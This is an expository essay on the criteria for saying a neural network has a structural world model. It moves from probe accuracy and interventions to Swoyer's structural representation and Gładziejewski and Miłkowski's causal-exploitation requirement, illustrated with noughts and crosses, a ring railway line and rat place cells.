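# When a neural network counts as having a structural world model: criteria beyond probe accuracy

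## What a probe score leaves open

A structural world model is a set of internal states in a neural network that represents some part of the world by sharing its structure. A street map represents a town in this way. Its junctions and distances correspond to those on the ground, which is why a traveller can use it to find the station. Researchers who claim to have found such a model in a network usually start with a probe, a simple function that predicts the state of the world, such as the positions of pieces on a board, from the network's internal states. Accurate predictions show that the network holds information about the board, but they don't establish that it has a model of the board.

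### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes each unit as computing a weighted sum of its inputs, applying a fixed function to the sum and passing the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the last layer's output does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers the units compute change with each input. A layer's activations are the numbers its units compute for a given input.

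A spreadsheet works in much the same way. Someone types numbers into the first column, formulas in the second column calculate new numbers from them, and formulas in the third column use those results. The formulas correspond to a network's weights, and the numbers currently in the second column correspond to its activations.

Probes got their name from Alain and Bengio, who in 2017, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, used simple linear classifiers to examine the intermediate layers of networks. To build one, a researcher picks a property, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, runs the network on sentences for which the answer is known, and records the activations *h* at some layer. The probe is then a formula of the form

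ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where ŷ is the prediction, *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a constant, and g converts the raw result into a prediction (for a yes-or-no property, into probabilities). Fitting the probe means adjusting *W* and *b* until its errors on the labelled sentences are small. The network itself does not change. The score is the share of correct predictions on further sentences that played no part in the fitting.

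Someone could take a house's hourly electricity readings for March, note whether anyone was home each hour, fit a formula that predicts occupancy from the readings, and test it on data from April. If the formula does well in April, that shows the readings carry information about whether the house is empty, even though the meter doesn't use that information.

A high score from a linear probe supports the claim that a linear formula can recover the property from the activations. A low score is less conclusive, because the activations may hold the information in a form that a linear formula misses. More flexible probes detect more, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that a flexible probe may itself compute the property from loosely related information. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes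 and use controls that compare the score with what a probe can achieve on random labels.

An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations while it processes an input. The rest of the computation then runs as usual, and the experimenter compares the output with what it would have been without the change. Ablation removes some of the activations, or the information they carry; patching replaces them with activations recorded from a different input. A home heating system can be tested in a similar way. If warming the thermostat with a lamp on a cold day shuts off the boiler, even though the room is no warmer, then the heating depends on what the thermostat registers. Warming an ordinary thermometer on the opposite wall doesn't affect the boiler, however accurate the thermometer is.

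In the singular-and-plural case, Millière and Buckner suggest erasing the information about number from the activations and leaving the rest intact. If the network's verbs agreed with their subjects before the erasure but not after it, that is evidence that the network relied on this information. They also suggest a subtler test that starts from the network's mistakes. Suppose the network gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe also classifies the activations for that sentence as plural. The experimenter shifts the activations towards values that the probe classifies as singular. If the network then produces the correct verb, there is some reason to think that an incorrect internal state caused the mistake.

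### Three senses of "world model"

The term "world model" is even less clearly defined. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the engineering literature, found no agreed definition. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed a spectrum that helps distinguish the meanings, and Melanie Mitchell illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers, which is no help with any question outside the table. A map of the planets lets its user work out which one is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

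In the map-like sense, a network has a world model if its activations represent the present state of some part of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adopts this sense and defines it formally using linear probes. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room observed by a camera. The model is the robot's situation on a simplified floor plan, which is enough to determine how the robot should move. The definition does not require the network to simulate the results of a move.

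In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is a simulator that predicts the effects of actions. In Zhu's notation, it learns a distribution p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next state *s*′ given the present state *s* and an action *a*. A system can use it to try out actions before taking any. Some people now also apply the term to programs that generate realistic video without taking actions into account, for which *World Models* suggests the term "generative simulators" instead. When engineers supply the predictor or train it as a separate module, nobody has to search for it. As Li and colleagues point out, an entire network may be a world model in this engineering sense and still not contain one in theirs.

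The remaining sense is behavioural. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street grid. It defines a network as having recovered such a world if, from every state, the network can generate all the sequences that the rules allow and no others. This definition does not depend on what happens inside the network. *General agents contain world models* (2025) takes a broadly similar approach, proving that one can extract a model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

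Behavioural tests can be very demanding, but the obvious ones, such as checking whether each move is legal, are not. Vafa and colleagues imagine a variant of Connect Four on a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, where players may drop a disk into any column that still has room. A program that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. They therefore compare whole continuations instead of single moves. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan, then took pairs of routes that arrive at the same junction with the same destination ahead. Both routes in a pair have the same legal continuations. The networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current junction in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the training data. But they scored between 0.05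 and 0.50 on treating the paired routes alike, where a network with a true map would score 1.

The failure had practical consequences. A network trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys 99% of the time without interference. The experimenters then replaced its chosen turn, at random steps, with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When each step had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid journeys fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. These results weaken the case for inferring a coherent street map from the probe, but they don't show what went wrong. The later layers may not have used the decodable location, or they may have used it but lacked an accurate representation of how the streets connect. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internal computations.

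Neither good nor bad behaviour settles whether a network has a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every board state in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The program is a smaller version of Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine of 1981, which holds an intelligent conversation by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. Whether a network has a structural world model therefore depends on its internal structure. Behaviour is evidence about that structure, and also the standard of success for judging whether the structure contributes to the network's performance.

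### A perfect copy that nothing reads

Flawless decoding can prove very little about how a network chooses its output. Suppose a network plays noughts and crosses, and its fourth layer has eighteen units. Units 1 to 9 hold the board, one unit per square, with 1 for a cross, −1 for a nought and 0 for an empty square. Units 10 to 18 hold nine other numbers. Every weight from units 1 to 9 into the fifth layer is zero, and no connections bypass that layer. If *a* stands for the first nine numbers and *b* for the other nine, the fourth layer's activations are *h* = (*a*, *b*), but the network's move is *f*(*b*), where *f* is whatever the later layers compute. A probe can therefore read the board perfectly from *a*, even though *a* has no effect on the move.

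A linear probe will succeed completely. It only needs to copy the first nine units and give the others a weight of zero, and then *Wh* = *a* for every position, including positions not used to fit the probe. If we then change the unit for the centre square from 1 to −1, the probe returns a nought in the centre, but the move is still *f*(*b*), exactly as before.

Refining the score would not have exposed this. A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations at one layer and on the labels. The probe would still score 100% if every layer above the fourth were deleted or filled with random weights. Two networks that are identical up to the fourth layer must get the same score from the same probe, even if one network's play depends entirely on *a* and the other ignores it.

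The network in the example may still have a world model, depending on *b*. The second half might also hold the board, in a code that is harder to read, in which case the network does use the state of the board and the probe has found a copy that the network doesn't use. Or the second half might hold the list of moves so far, which the later layers use to look up a reply, as if in a table. Either kind of network could play without a mistake.

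Training is unlikely to preserve a perfect copy made of nine units that contribute nothing, but unused information in general can survive more easily. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that all the layers share. Barez and colleagues write the total after layer ℓ as the encoded input plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added to it. What an early layer adds therefore stays in the total unless a later addition cancels it, and a probe can still find it there when later layers no longer use it. They call such information "leftover". Experiments have found related gaps between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials on which the model had given a wrong one. *Pretty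 Linear Liars* (2026) reports probes that decode a quantity well along directions that fail the test of intervention.

### Four questions

An accurate probe leaves four questions to answer before we can conclude that a network has a structural world model. Their order matters because a network can only use a correspondence that exists, and its success can only depend on a correspondence it uses.

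1. Is there a correspondence? A probe that decodes nine squares one at a time has established nine separate matches. A map offers more than a list of places, since the relations between points on the paper match the relations between places in the town. For a board, the relations might be that two squares are adjacent or that three of them form a line, and one has to find out whether anything in the activations matches those.

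2. Is it used? For the first nine units of the constructed network the answer is no, and one changed unit was enough to establish it. In a real network the same information may lie in several places at once, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network makes no use of it.

3. Does success depend on its structure? An intervention that alters the network's move shows that the move depends on those activations. It leaves open whether the network plays well because relations among the activations match relations on the board. Nine independent switches, each wired to its own consequences, would also alter the move. The measure has to be success at the game, legal or winning moves, and a merely different move will not do.

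4. Does the network reason with it? A traveller who finds a bridge closed can work out from the map a route that she has never walked. The counterpart in a network would be a computation that starts from activations representing one state of the board and arrives at something further about the board, such as the position after a reply or a threat two moves away. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding version, common in cognitive science, on which the system must be able to run its model "offline", to simulate possible futures and evaluate alternatives. A network could use an excellent map of the present position to choose a move and never do anything of the kind.

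## Swoyer: sharing a structure so that one can reason from it

A traveller who uses a map to work out a detour is reasoning about the town by reasoning about the map. The philosopher Chris Swoyer (1991) called this surrogative reasoning, and he tried to say exactly what the map and the town must have in common for it to work. *Interactive Hypotheses* (Redmond and Lopez-Orellana, 2023) quotes his opening examples. Engineers test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel to learn how a new wing will respond to wind shear, which is safer than testing the wing on an airliner in flight. People also use numbers to represent the lengths of objects, calculate with the numbers, and use the result to draw a conclusion about the objects. The thing being reasoned about, such as the aircraft or the town, is the target, and its stand-in is the vehicle. In a neural network, the vehicle would be some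 of the activations.

Swoyer's answer was that the vehicle and its target share a structure. He called such a vehicle a structural representation, although later writers tend to reserve the name for cases where some system also uses the shared structure. Besides models and measurements, he meant the idea to cover several kinds of mental representation and even logicians' practice of treating the natural numbers as sets.

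### What a mapping has to keep

"Structure" is used here in the set-theoretic sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016). A structure is a set of objects *U* together with a set of relations *R* on those objects, written ⟨*U*, *R*⟩. The kind of object, such as a desk or a planet, doesn't matter. A relation, too, is only a list of the objects it holds between. Among three people of different heights, "is taller than" is a list of three ordered pairs.

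A mapping *f* takes each object in the target to an object in the vehicle, and it pairs each relation *R* that matters in the target with some relation *R*\* in the vehicle. If *R* holds between two objects at a time, *f* preserves *R* when

*R*(*x*, *y*) implies *R*\*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)),

and counter-preserves it when the implication runs the other way:

*R*\*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) implies *R*(*x*, *y*).

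An isomorphism preserves and counter-preserves every relation, and it matches the objects one to one, with none left over on either side. Swoyer's weaker mappings, which he called Δ/Ψ-morphisms, need to preserve only the relations in one set, Δ, and counter-preserve only those in another, Ψ. A relation may belong to both sets, one or neither.

Measurement shows what the two halves are for. Suppose someone wants to know whether planks of 30 and 45 centimetres will fit end to end on an 80-centimetre shelf. The mapping takes each object to its length in centimetres, pairing "is shorter than" with "is less than" and laying end to end with addition. Because the mapping preserves the end-to-end relation, she may move from a fact about the planks, that they are to lie end to end, to a sum, 30 + 45 = 75. The number 75 is less than 80, and because the mapping counter-preserves "is shorter than", she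 may conclude, without moving the planks, that together they are shorter than the shelf.

The inference relies on only two relations, so it works even though the mapping she used is far from an isomorphism. Two planks of equal length would share a number, most numbers are not assigned to any plank in the house, and the colour of the wood has no counterpart.

Representations contain mistakes, which is another reason to require less than isomorphism. A town plan that shows one alley too many is still a plan of the town, though a slightly wrong one, and it would not be if representation required isomorphism. In *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, Pero and Suárez (2015) recount how defenders of structural accounts have retreated from isomorphism to a series of weaker mappings, and they argue that each of these still excludes some kind of inaccuracy found in working models. Their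 main case is the old model of a gas as a swarm of tiny elastic balls. Billiard balls are hard and shiny and molecules are neither, which is harmless. But the model also implies that a gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container, whereas experiments show that for a given gas it depends on density and temperature. Despite this error, it is still a model of gases. Pero and Suárez conclude that structural mappings help us judge how accurate a representation is, but can't be what makes it a representation.

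Their conclusion matters a great deal to anyone who wants to define scientific representation by mappings alone, but less to someone judging a neural network. That person can accept that a structural correspondence may be partial, covering some relations but not others and failing on some inputs, and then ask separately what else the network must do with it.

### Six stations on a circle

Six stations, A to F, lie in order on a ring line. Trains run in both directions and take ten minutes between neighbouring stations, not counting time at platforms. On a sheet of paper, six points, *a* to *f*, lie in order around a circle, with neighbouring points 60 degrees apart. The mapping takes each station to the point with the same letter.

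The relations in the target are "is ten minutes from", "is twenty minutes from" and "is thirty minutes from", always by the quicker way round. Their partners on the paper are "is 60 degrees from", "is 120 degrees from" and "is 180 degrees from". The mapping preserves and counter-preserves all three, so a single formula gives the travel time between any two stations:

time in minutes = (shorter arc in degrees) / 6.

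A reader can find the time from B to F by measuring the arc from *b* to *f*. The shorter arc passes through *a* and covers 120 degrees, so the journey takes 20 minutes. Drawing the circle requires only the order of the stations and the times between neighbours. Six of the fifteen pairs of stations are neighbours, and the reader can work out the times for the other nine from the circle.

Now suppose someone draws the points in the right order but bunches *a*, *b* and *c* together at the top. Anyone using the drawing can still count the stops from B to F correctly, but will get the times wrong by measuring arcs. We therefore can't say whether the drawing corresponds to the line until we specify which relations we mean, and a claim that a network contains a "map" must specify them too.

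The draughtsman's next drawing satisfies one half of the definition but not the other. He joins neighbouring points with straight lines, but by mistake he also joins *a* to *d*. Every pair of neighbouring stations still has its line, so the drawing preserves "is next to", but it no longer counter-preserves it. A passenger who trusts the extra line will expect the trip from A to D to take ten minutes, when it takes thirty. If he had instead left out the line from *b* to *c*, a passenger might overlook a direct connection, but no line would lead her to expect one that doesn't exist.

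### Why a correspondence comes too cheap

Six mugs on a kitchen shelf would serve as well as the six points, if we may choose the relations among them. We can assign each station its own mug, in any order, and define two mugs as "ten apart" if their stations are ten minutes apart, and likewise for twenty and thirty. The mapping from stations to mugs is then an isomorphism, because the relations among the mugs are copied from the relations among the stations. This works for all 720 ways of assigning the stations to the mugs.

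The general construction requires a target with a relation *R* and a vehicle with at least as many objects as the target. Any one-to-one mapping *f* from the target's objects to the vehicle's will do, and *R*\* is defined to hold between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*. The resulting correspondence shows only that the vehicle has enough objects. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that science would then reveal little more than how many things there are. *Structural Representation Again* (2013), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, applies the same reasoning to claims of structural representation. It states that the reasoning assumes that relations are nothing more than lists, that the domain of objects is reasonably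 definite, and that every relation on that domain counts.

We should give up the last of these assumptions and settle the relation before looking for the mapping. Suppose neighbouring stations must correspond to mugs that stand side by side. The ring has six pairs of neighbours but a row of six mugs has only five, so no assignment of stations to mugs will work. On the circle, with the arcs chosen in advance, only 12 of the 720 possible assignments get every travel time right, because station A can go to any of the six points but the others must then follow in order, in one direction or the other. A random assignment would have a one in sixty chance of succeeding, so a correspondence that holds is informative because it could easily have failed.

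A layer of activations gives a researcher far more freedom to choose relations than a kitchen shelf does. Each station might produce a list of several thousand numbers, and as long as the six lists differ, one can write a table that relates them as the travel times require. A very flexible probe comes close to writing that table, which is one way to understand Barez and colleagues' warning that such a probe may compute the property itself. The distance between activations, or the angle between them measured from their common centre, is a better candidate because a researcher can specify it before examining the activations and may then find that it doesn't fit the travel times. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, whose account builds on this one, also require that the match help cause the system's success.

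Fixing the relations on the vehicle does not settle what it represents. The even hours on a clock face, two to twelve, correspond to the six points as well as the stations do. An example from physics, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit have the same mathematical structure. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, calls this the uniqueness problem. It threatens her own theory, on which a mental state represents whatever it maps onto in the right way, since every such state will map onto more than one thing outside the head. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, sensibly concedes that a structure-preserving mapping makes something only a potential representation, and that a further mechanism, either a causal link or somebody's intention, settles which of the possible targets it is about. If a network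 had learned a circle from railway timetables, that history would be a reason to say the circle represents the stations rather than the hours.

We also have to specify which of the target's relations we mean. Pero and Suárez point out that a physical object has a structure only under a description, and that every real object has many structures, perhaps infinitely many. Our ring line has travel times, distances in metres, fares, and an order in which the stations opened. If a set of activations corresponds to the fares, that isn't evidence that it corresponds to the travel times.

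### Who does the reasoning

In the circle example, a person did all the reasoning by measuring the arc from *b* to *f*, dividing by six and concluding that the journey takes twenty minutes. Most of Swoyer's examples also involve a person who knows what the vehicle stands for and draws the conclusion. Many philosophers of science have made such a person part of the definition of representation, so that nothing represents anything until someone uses it to do so.

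Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold the most permissive version of this view. In their favourite example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar if someone at the table says that it does. Critics rightly reply that nobody will learn much about Madagascar from the salt shaker. A user can stipulate what an object represents, but to reason from the object, she needs it to share a structure with what it represents. Callender and Cohen also hold that the salt shaker gets its power to represent from the mind of the person who chose it. The states of that mind can't get theirs in the same way, or a second mind would have to interpret the first, and so on without end. So some representations must represent without anyone interpreting them, and this bears on neural networks. Swoyer needs such representations too, because his account includes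 mental representations.

Philosophers of science have been debating whether scientists can use a deep network as a representation of the thing it makes predictions about. This is a different question from whether a network's activations could be structural representations in Swoyer's sense, though the two are easy to confuse. Kieval traces the debate in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. The sceptics observe that a network's weights and units seldom stand for anything a scientist could name, so she can't reason from the parts of the network to the parts of, say, a storm. Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that they were requiring too close a resemblance. Scientists learn from toy models, which are drastically simplified and resemble their targets very little, because they know how to interpret them. She argued that networks represent in much the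 same way.

Kieval agrees that interpretation is what matters, but denies that it takes place with deep networks. Someone working with a toy model divides it into parts, decides what each part stands for, and reasons from one to another. Someone working with a deep network usually feeds in the data and reads off the prediction. The inference has the form "the model says that P, therefore C", and nobody interprets the calculations in between. So an off-the-shelf network doesn't represent its target on the stricter theories of scientific representation. More permissive theories could say that it does, but Kieval worries that they would do so by counting any inference from one thing to another as surrogative reasoning, making the term nearly meaningless.

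Kieval's own solution is to look at how engineers design the network. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has built-in constraints that push its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, under which no side of a triangle may be longer than the other two combined. Kieval suggests that such design choices give scientists some reason to expect that what the network learns will follow the real structure of proteins, even if they can't interpret what it has learned.

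The most useful part of his paper here is its discussion of probes and patching. He argues that these methods aim to show that a network uses certain information and that the information helps it predict accurately. Showing this explains the network, but it need not give scientists anything from which they can reason about storms or proteins. His complaint may well be fair as a point about scientific method, but anyone asking whether the network has a structural world model is trying to explain the network.

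Kieval also writes that the network itself must be the user of the representations it has learned, since people can't picture spaces of so many dimensions. But this doesn't follow, because a set of activations may have no user. In the noughts-and-crosses network, for example, nothing used the spare copy of the board until the probe was applied.

Suppose a network is trained to answer questions about travel times on the ring line, and at one of its layers the activations for the six stations lie on a circle, evenly spaced and in the right order. A researcher plots them, measures the arc between B and F, and correctly concludes that the journey takes twenty minutes. She is doing surrogative reasoning, but the network may not be. It may look up its answer in a table of fifteen stored times, without using the circle. Or its later layers may take the positions of the two stations on the circle,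 work out the angle between them and convert it into minutes. In that case the network itself would be reasoning from the circle, whether or not anyone had plotted the activations.

One can state what the network would have to do a little more exactly. Let *G* be a change in the world, such as riding clockwise for twenty minutes, which takes a passenger from B to D. Let *g* be an operation on activations, in this case a turn of 120 degrees, which takes the point for B to the point for D. The operation keeps in step with the world if, for every station *x*,

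*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*G*(*x*)).

The equation means that encoding a station and then turning the circle gives the same point as making the journey and then encoding the station where it ends. The researcher can easily satisfy it by rotating her own plot by hand. For the reasoning to belong to the network, its layers have to compute *g*, and the network's answer has to depend on the result.

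## Gładziejewski and Miłkowski: the match must cause success

If the ring-line network relies on its table of stored times, its answers will stay right however we rearrange its circle of activations. The intact circle corresponds to the line as well as it would in a network that measured the arc, so Swoyer's definition doesn't distinguish the two networks. In *Structural representations*, the philosophers Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) distinguish them by also requiring that the correspondence help cause the system's success. They count the vehicle as an S-representation, their name for a structural representation, only if the system exploits the correspondence in this way.

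### Fuel for success

Before Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) and Nicholas Shea (2007, 2014) had described the correspondence between a representation and its target as "fuel for success", a resource that helps an organism get things done. Requiring the correspondence to cause success also answers the objection that correspondences are too easy to find. Six mugs may correspond to six stations under some mapping, but that mapping doesn't help anyone catch a train. As far as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski knew, though, nobody had explained in detail what exploiting a correspondence consists in.

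They were also responding to William Ramsey, who in 2007 challenged cognitive scientists to show that the things they call representations function as representations. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, explains that for Ramsey a representation must be about something, and the system that contains it must use it as a representation. Facchin illustrates the second requirement with the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because of that link. But nobody would say that the pin represents the trigger, because it is just one step in a causal chain. Maps are a more promising comparison because everyone agrees that they are representations. If some internal state does for a brain what a map does for a traveller, it has a good claim to be a representation too.

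According to Ramsey, we sometimes can't understand how an agent succeeds without mentioning the similarity between a vehicle and its target. A person could accept this and still hold that "representation" is a convenient way of speaking or a useful fiction. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski wanted a stronger account, in which the similarity is literally one of the causes of success. If it is, then whether a network has a structural representation is a matter of fact, even if nobody finds it helpful to describe the network that way.

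Gładziejewski and Miłkowski disagree about how much of Ramsey's framework to keep. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness, Not Method"), a critique of his co-author's book, Miłkowski argues that Ramsey's classification of representations led Gładziejewski to the overly strong claim that only structural representations are genuine. Gładziejewski (2017) replied in *Mechaniczne reprezentacje strukturalne i niemechanistyczna psychologia potoczna?* that, among representations that no person has to interpret, structural ones are the only kind that clearly meets Ramsey's challenge. Someone judging a network doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the causal requirement defines structural representations whether or not other kinds exist.

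### Succeeding at a function

A traveller succeeds with a map if she reaches the station she wants to reach. A group of brain cells or a layer of activations doesn't want anything, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take their notion of success from the theory of mechanisms. A mechanism is an organised set of parts that together give a larger system some capacity, and each part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. For example, the heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic noise, but its function is pumping because only the pumping contributes to circulation.

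For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, a structural representation is part of a mechanism and contributes to the mechanism's capacity by corresponding to a target. When the mechanism succeeds, this is partly because the correspondence is good enough. The mechanism can also fail because the correspondence is too poor, just as circulation can fail because the heart pumps too weakly.

This makes success relative to a capacity. A circle of stations might help a network give travel times but be useless for working out fares, so anyone who claims that the circle contributes to success has to specify the task. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow success to be measured by how often the system reaches a certain standard, the probability that it will, or any other measure that scientists in the field respect.

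Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use "vehicle" for the whole structure. They note that Ramsey prefers to use the term for the parts, such as the individual symbols on a map. They choose the whole because they are interested in relations, which require more than one part. For example, measuring an arc on a sheet of paper requires at least two points.

### Woodward's condition

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take their definition of "cause" from the philosopher James Woodward, whose theory is one of several that treat a cause as something one could manipulate to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the approach with a barometer. The barometer's reading is correlated with storms because atmospheric pressure affects both. But moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the storms.

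Under Woodward's condition, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski label (M), a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if, in some set of background circumstances B, intervening to change X alone would also change Y.

An interference with X counts as an intervention in this sense only if it affects Y solely through X and is not correlated with any other cause of Y. Someone who pushed the barometer's needle down only on days when the pressure was already falling would find that storms often followed, but would learn nothing about whether the needle caused them. The encyclopedia suggests choosing the needle's position with a randomising device. An intervention doesn't have to be carried out by a person. A draught that moved the needle would also count, provided it had no other connection with the weather.

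### More match, more success

For representations, X is the degree of structural correspondence between the vehicle and its target, or how many of the target's relations the mapping preserves. Y is the degree of success, or how well the system does its job. The thesis is that intervening to raise or lower X should systematically change Y in the same direction.

In the ring line example, take the network that measures arcs on its circle. Let X be the share of the fifteen pairs of stations whose arc fits their travel time, and let Y be the share of questions the network answers correctly when people ask about each pair equally often. Both start at 15/15. If we move the point *b* on top of *a*, the arcs no longer fit for the five pairs that include B, and both X and Y fall to 10/15. If we instead swap *a* and *b*, the only arcs that still fit are the one between A and B and the six among the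 other four stations, so both fall to 7/15. In either case, moving the points back returns X and Y to 15/15.

In the network with the stored table, the same exchange also lowers X to 7/15, but Y stays at 15/15. The requirement can therefore exclude a network that contains a perfect correspondence.

By comparison, turning the whole circle by 60 degrees moves every point, so the activations for all six stations change, but the arcs between them do not. X and Y also stay the same. In this network, success depends on the relations between the points, so the size of a change to the activations is a poor guide to its effect on success.

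Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect a closer match to bring more success only up to a point. All useful maps leave things out, and beyond some level of detail a closer match may make no difference or even do harm. One reason is that extra detail makes a map slower to use. A street map that showed every paving stone would take so long to search that a traveller would do better to ask someone. Their other reason is overfitting, which happens when a statistical model fits the accidents of the data it was built from and so predicts new cases badly, as a map would if its surveyor had drawn every parked van as a wall.

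The second reason is less convincing than the first. The surveyor's map closely matches the town as it was on one day, but it matches the lasting layout of the streets less well than a map without the vans would. If the map is meant to represent the streets, the problem is that it corresponds to them too little, and we needn't suppose that there was too much correspondence.

A limited range also makes it easier for a defender of the world model to explain away a negative result. If an intervention improves the match but not the network's performance, the defender can say that the match was already good enough. The result is harder to explain away if the network still succeeds as researchers reduce the match step by step until none is left.

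### An imagined experiment on a rat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, which tend to fire when the rat is in particular places. On a widely held view, these cells form a map of the rat's surroundings. The closer two places are, the more their cells tend to be active together. This correspondence doesn't depend on where the cells lie in the brain, so the cells for two neighbouring corners of a maze may be far apart in the hippocampus.

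Experimenters usually test a rat's navigation by measuring how well it finds food in a maze without reliable landmarks. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask us to imagine putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and then distorting the pattern of joint activity in its place cells by a known amount, so that its map fits the maze less well. If the rat exploits the match between map and maze, it should get worse at finding the food in proportion to the distortion. They add that the intervention should affect performance only by changing the match. A drug that scrambled the place cells but also made the rat drowsy would prove little, because a drowsy rat would find less food even with a perfect map.

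They propose this as a thought experiment and report no results. They also predict a proportional loss of success, which their general thesis doesn't require. A rat might cope with small distortions because any roughly correct direction leads to the food, then suddenly fail when a larger distortion sends it down the wrong corridor. Its success would still depend on the match, but not proportionally.

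*Neural representations unobserved* (2023) argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neural activity at any scale. This is a reason to treat the rat as an illustration of what the requirement means, not as evidence that any brain meets it. Artificial networks are easier to test, since experimenters can record every activation and set it to any value.

### Could the vehicle be the real cause?

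An experimenter can change the match between the rat's map and the maze only by altering the map or the maze, just as someone can change whether a key fits a lock only by altering the key or the lock. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski see that this invites an objection. If altering the map is enough to change how well the rat finds its food, it seems simpler to say that the map's structure causes the success. The relation between the map and the maze would then have no causal role.

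Their reply depends on the difference between changing what a system does and changing whether it succeeds. Altering the rat's map may make the rat turn left where it used to turn right, but whether that helps depends on where the food is. If someone rearranges the maze to match the altered map, the rat will behave differently and find its food as well as before. Similarly, filing a key may stop it from opening the front door and make it open the back door.

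The same is true of the ring line. Suppose the railway rebuilds the line so that stations A and B swap places, with neighbouring stations still ten minutes apart. The table shows the number of station pairs, out of fifteen, for which the network that measures arcs gives the right time.

| | Original line | Line with A and B exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original circle | 15 | 7 |
| Circle with *a* and *b* exchanged | 7 | 15 |

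The network's answers depend only on its circle, so each row contains a single set of answers. Exchanging the two points changes those answers in the same way whichever line is outside, but it lowers the score by eight on the original line and raises it by eight on the rebuilt one. You can therefore predict whether the network will do better or worse from how the match changed, but not from how the circle changed alone.

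Gładziejewski and Miłkowski put this in Woodward's terms. He wants a causal relationship to be systematic, so that particular values of X go with particular values of Y, and stable, so that it still holds when background conditions change. The relation between the vehicle's structure and success meets neither condition, because it varies with the target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the match is what matters causally, since its relation to success meets both.

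### Does the reply work?

The argument works, but it establishes less than Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim. By condition (M), the structure of the vehicle is also a cause of success. (M) requires only that changing X would change Y in some background circumstances. The original ring line provides such circumstances, since exchanging *a* and *b* while leaving the line alone lowers the score from 15 to 7. This relationship is unstable, but it is still causal. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, describes a slightly modified version of (M) as a minimal condition, and treats stability as a further way in which one true causal claim may be better than another. So the vehicle's structure and the match are both causes of success, and the match gives the better explanation.

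The advantage remains even if the target never changes. If nobody ever rebuilds the line, the original circle always scores 15 and the altered one always scores 7, so the relation between arrangement and score is stable. But Woodward has a second standard, proportionality, which concerns how fully a causal claim captures the conditions under which the effect varies. In his example, a pigeon pecks at red targets. Saying that a scarlet target causes it to peck is true, but leaves out that crimson would have done as well. Similarly, crediting the network's success to its particular arrangement of points leaves out that eleven others would give the same travel times. All twelve arrangements fit the line, so that fit is the more proportional cause of the success.

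For a single line, an opponent could correctly reply that "being one of these twelve arrangements" is a fact about the vehicle alone. But if the line is rebuilt, a different twelve succeed, and only the match explains why the list has changed. Experiments on networks should therefore vary the target as well as the activations if they are meant to show that the match matters, and not just the vehicle.

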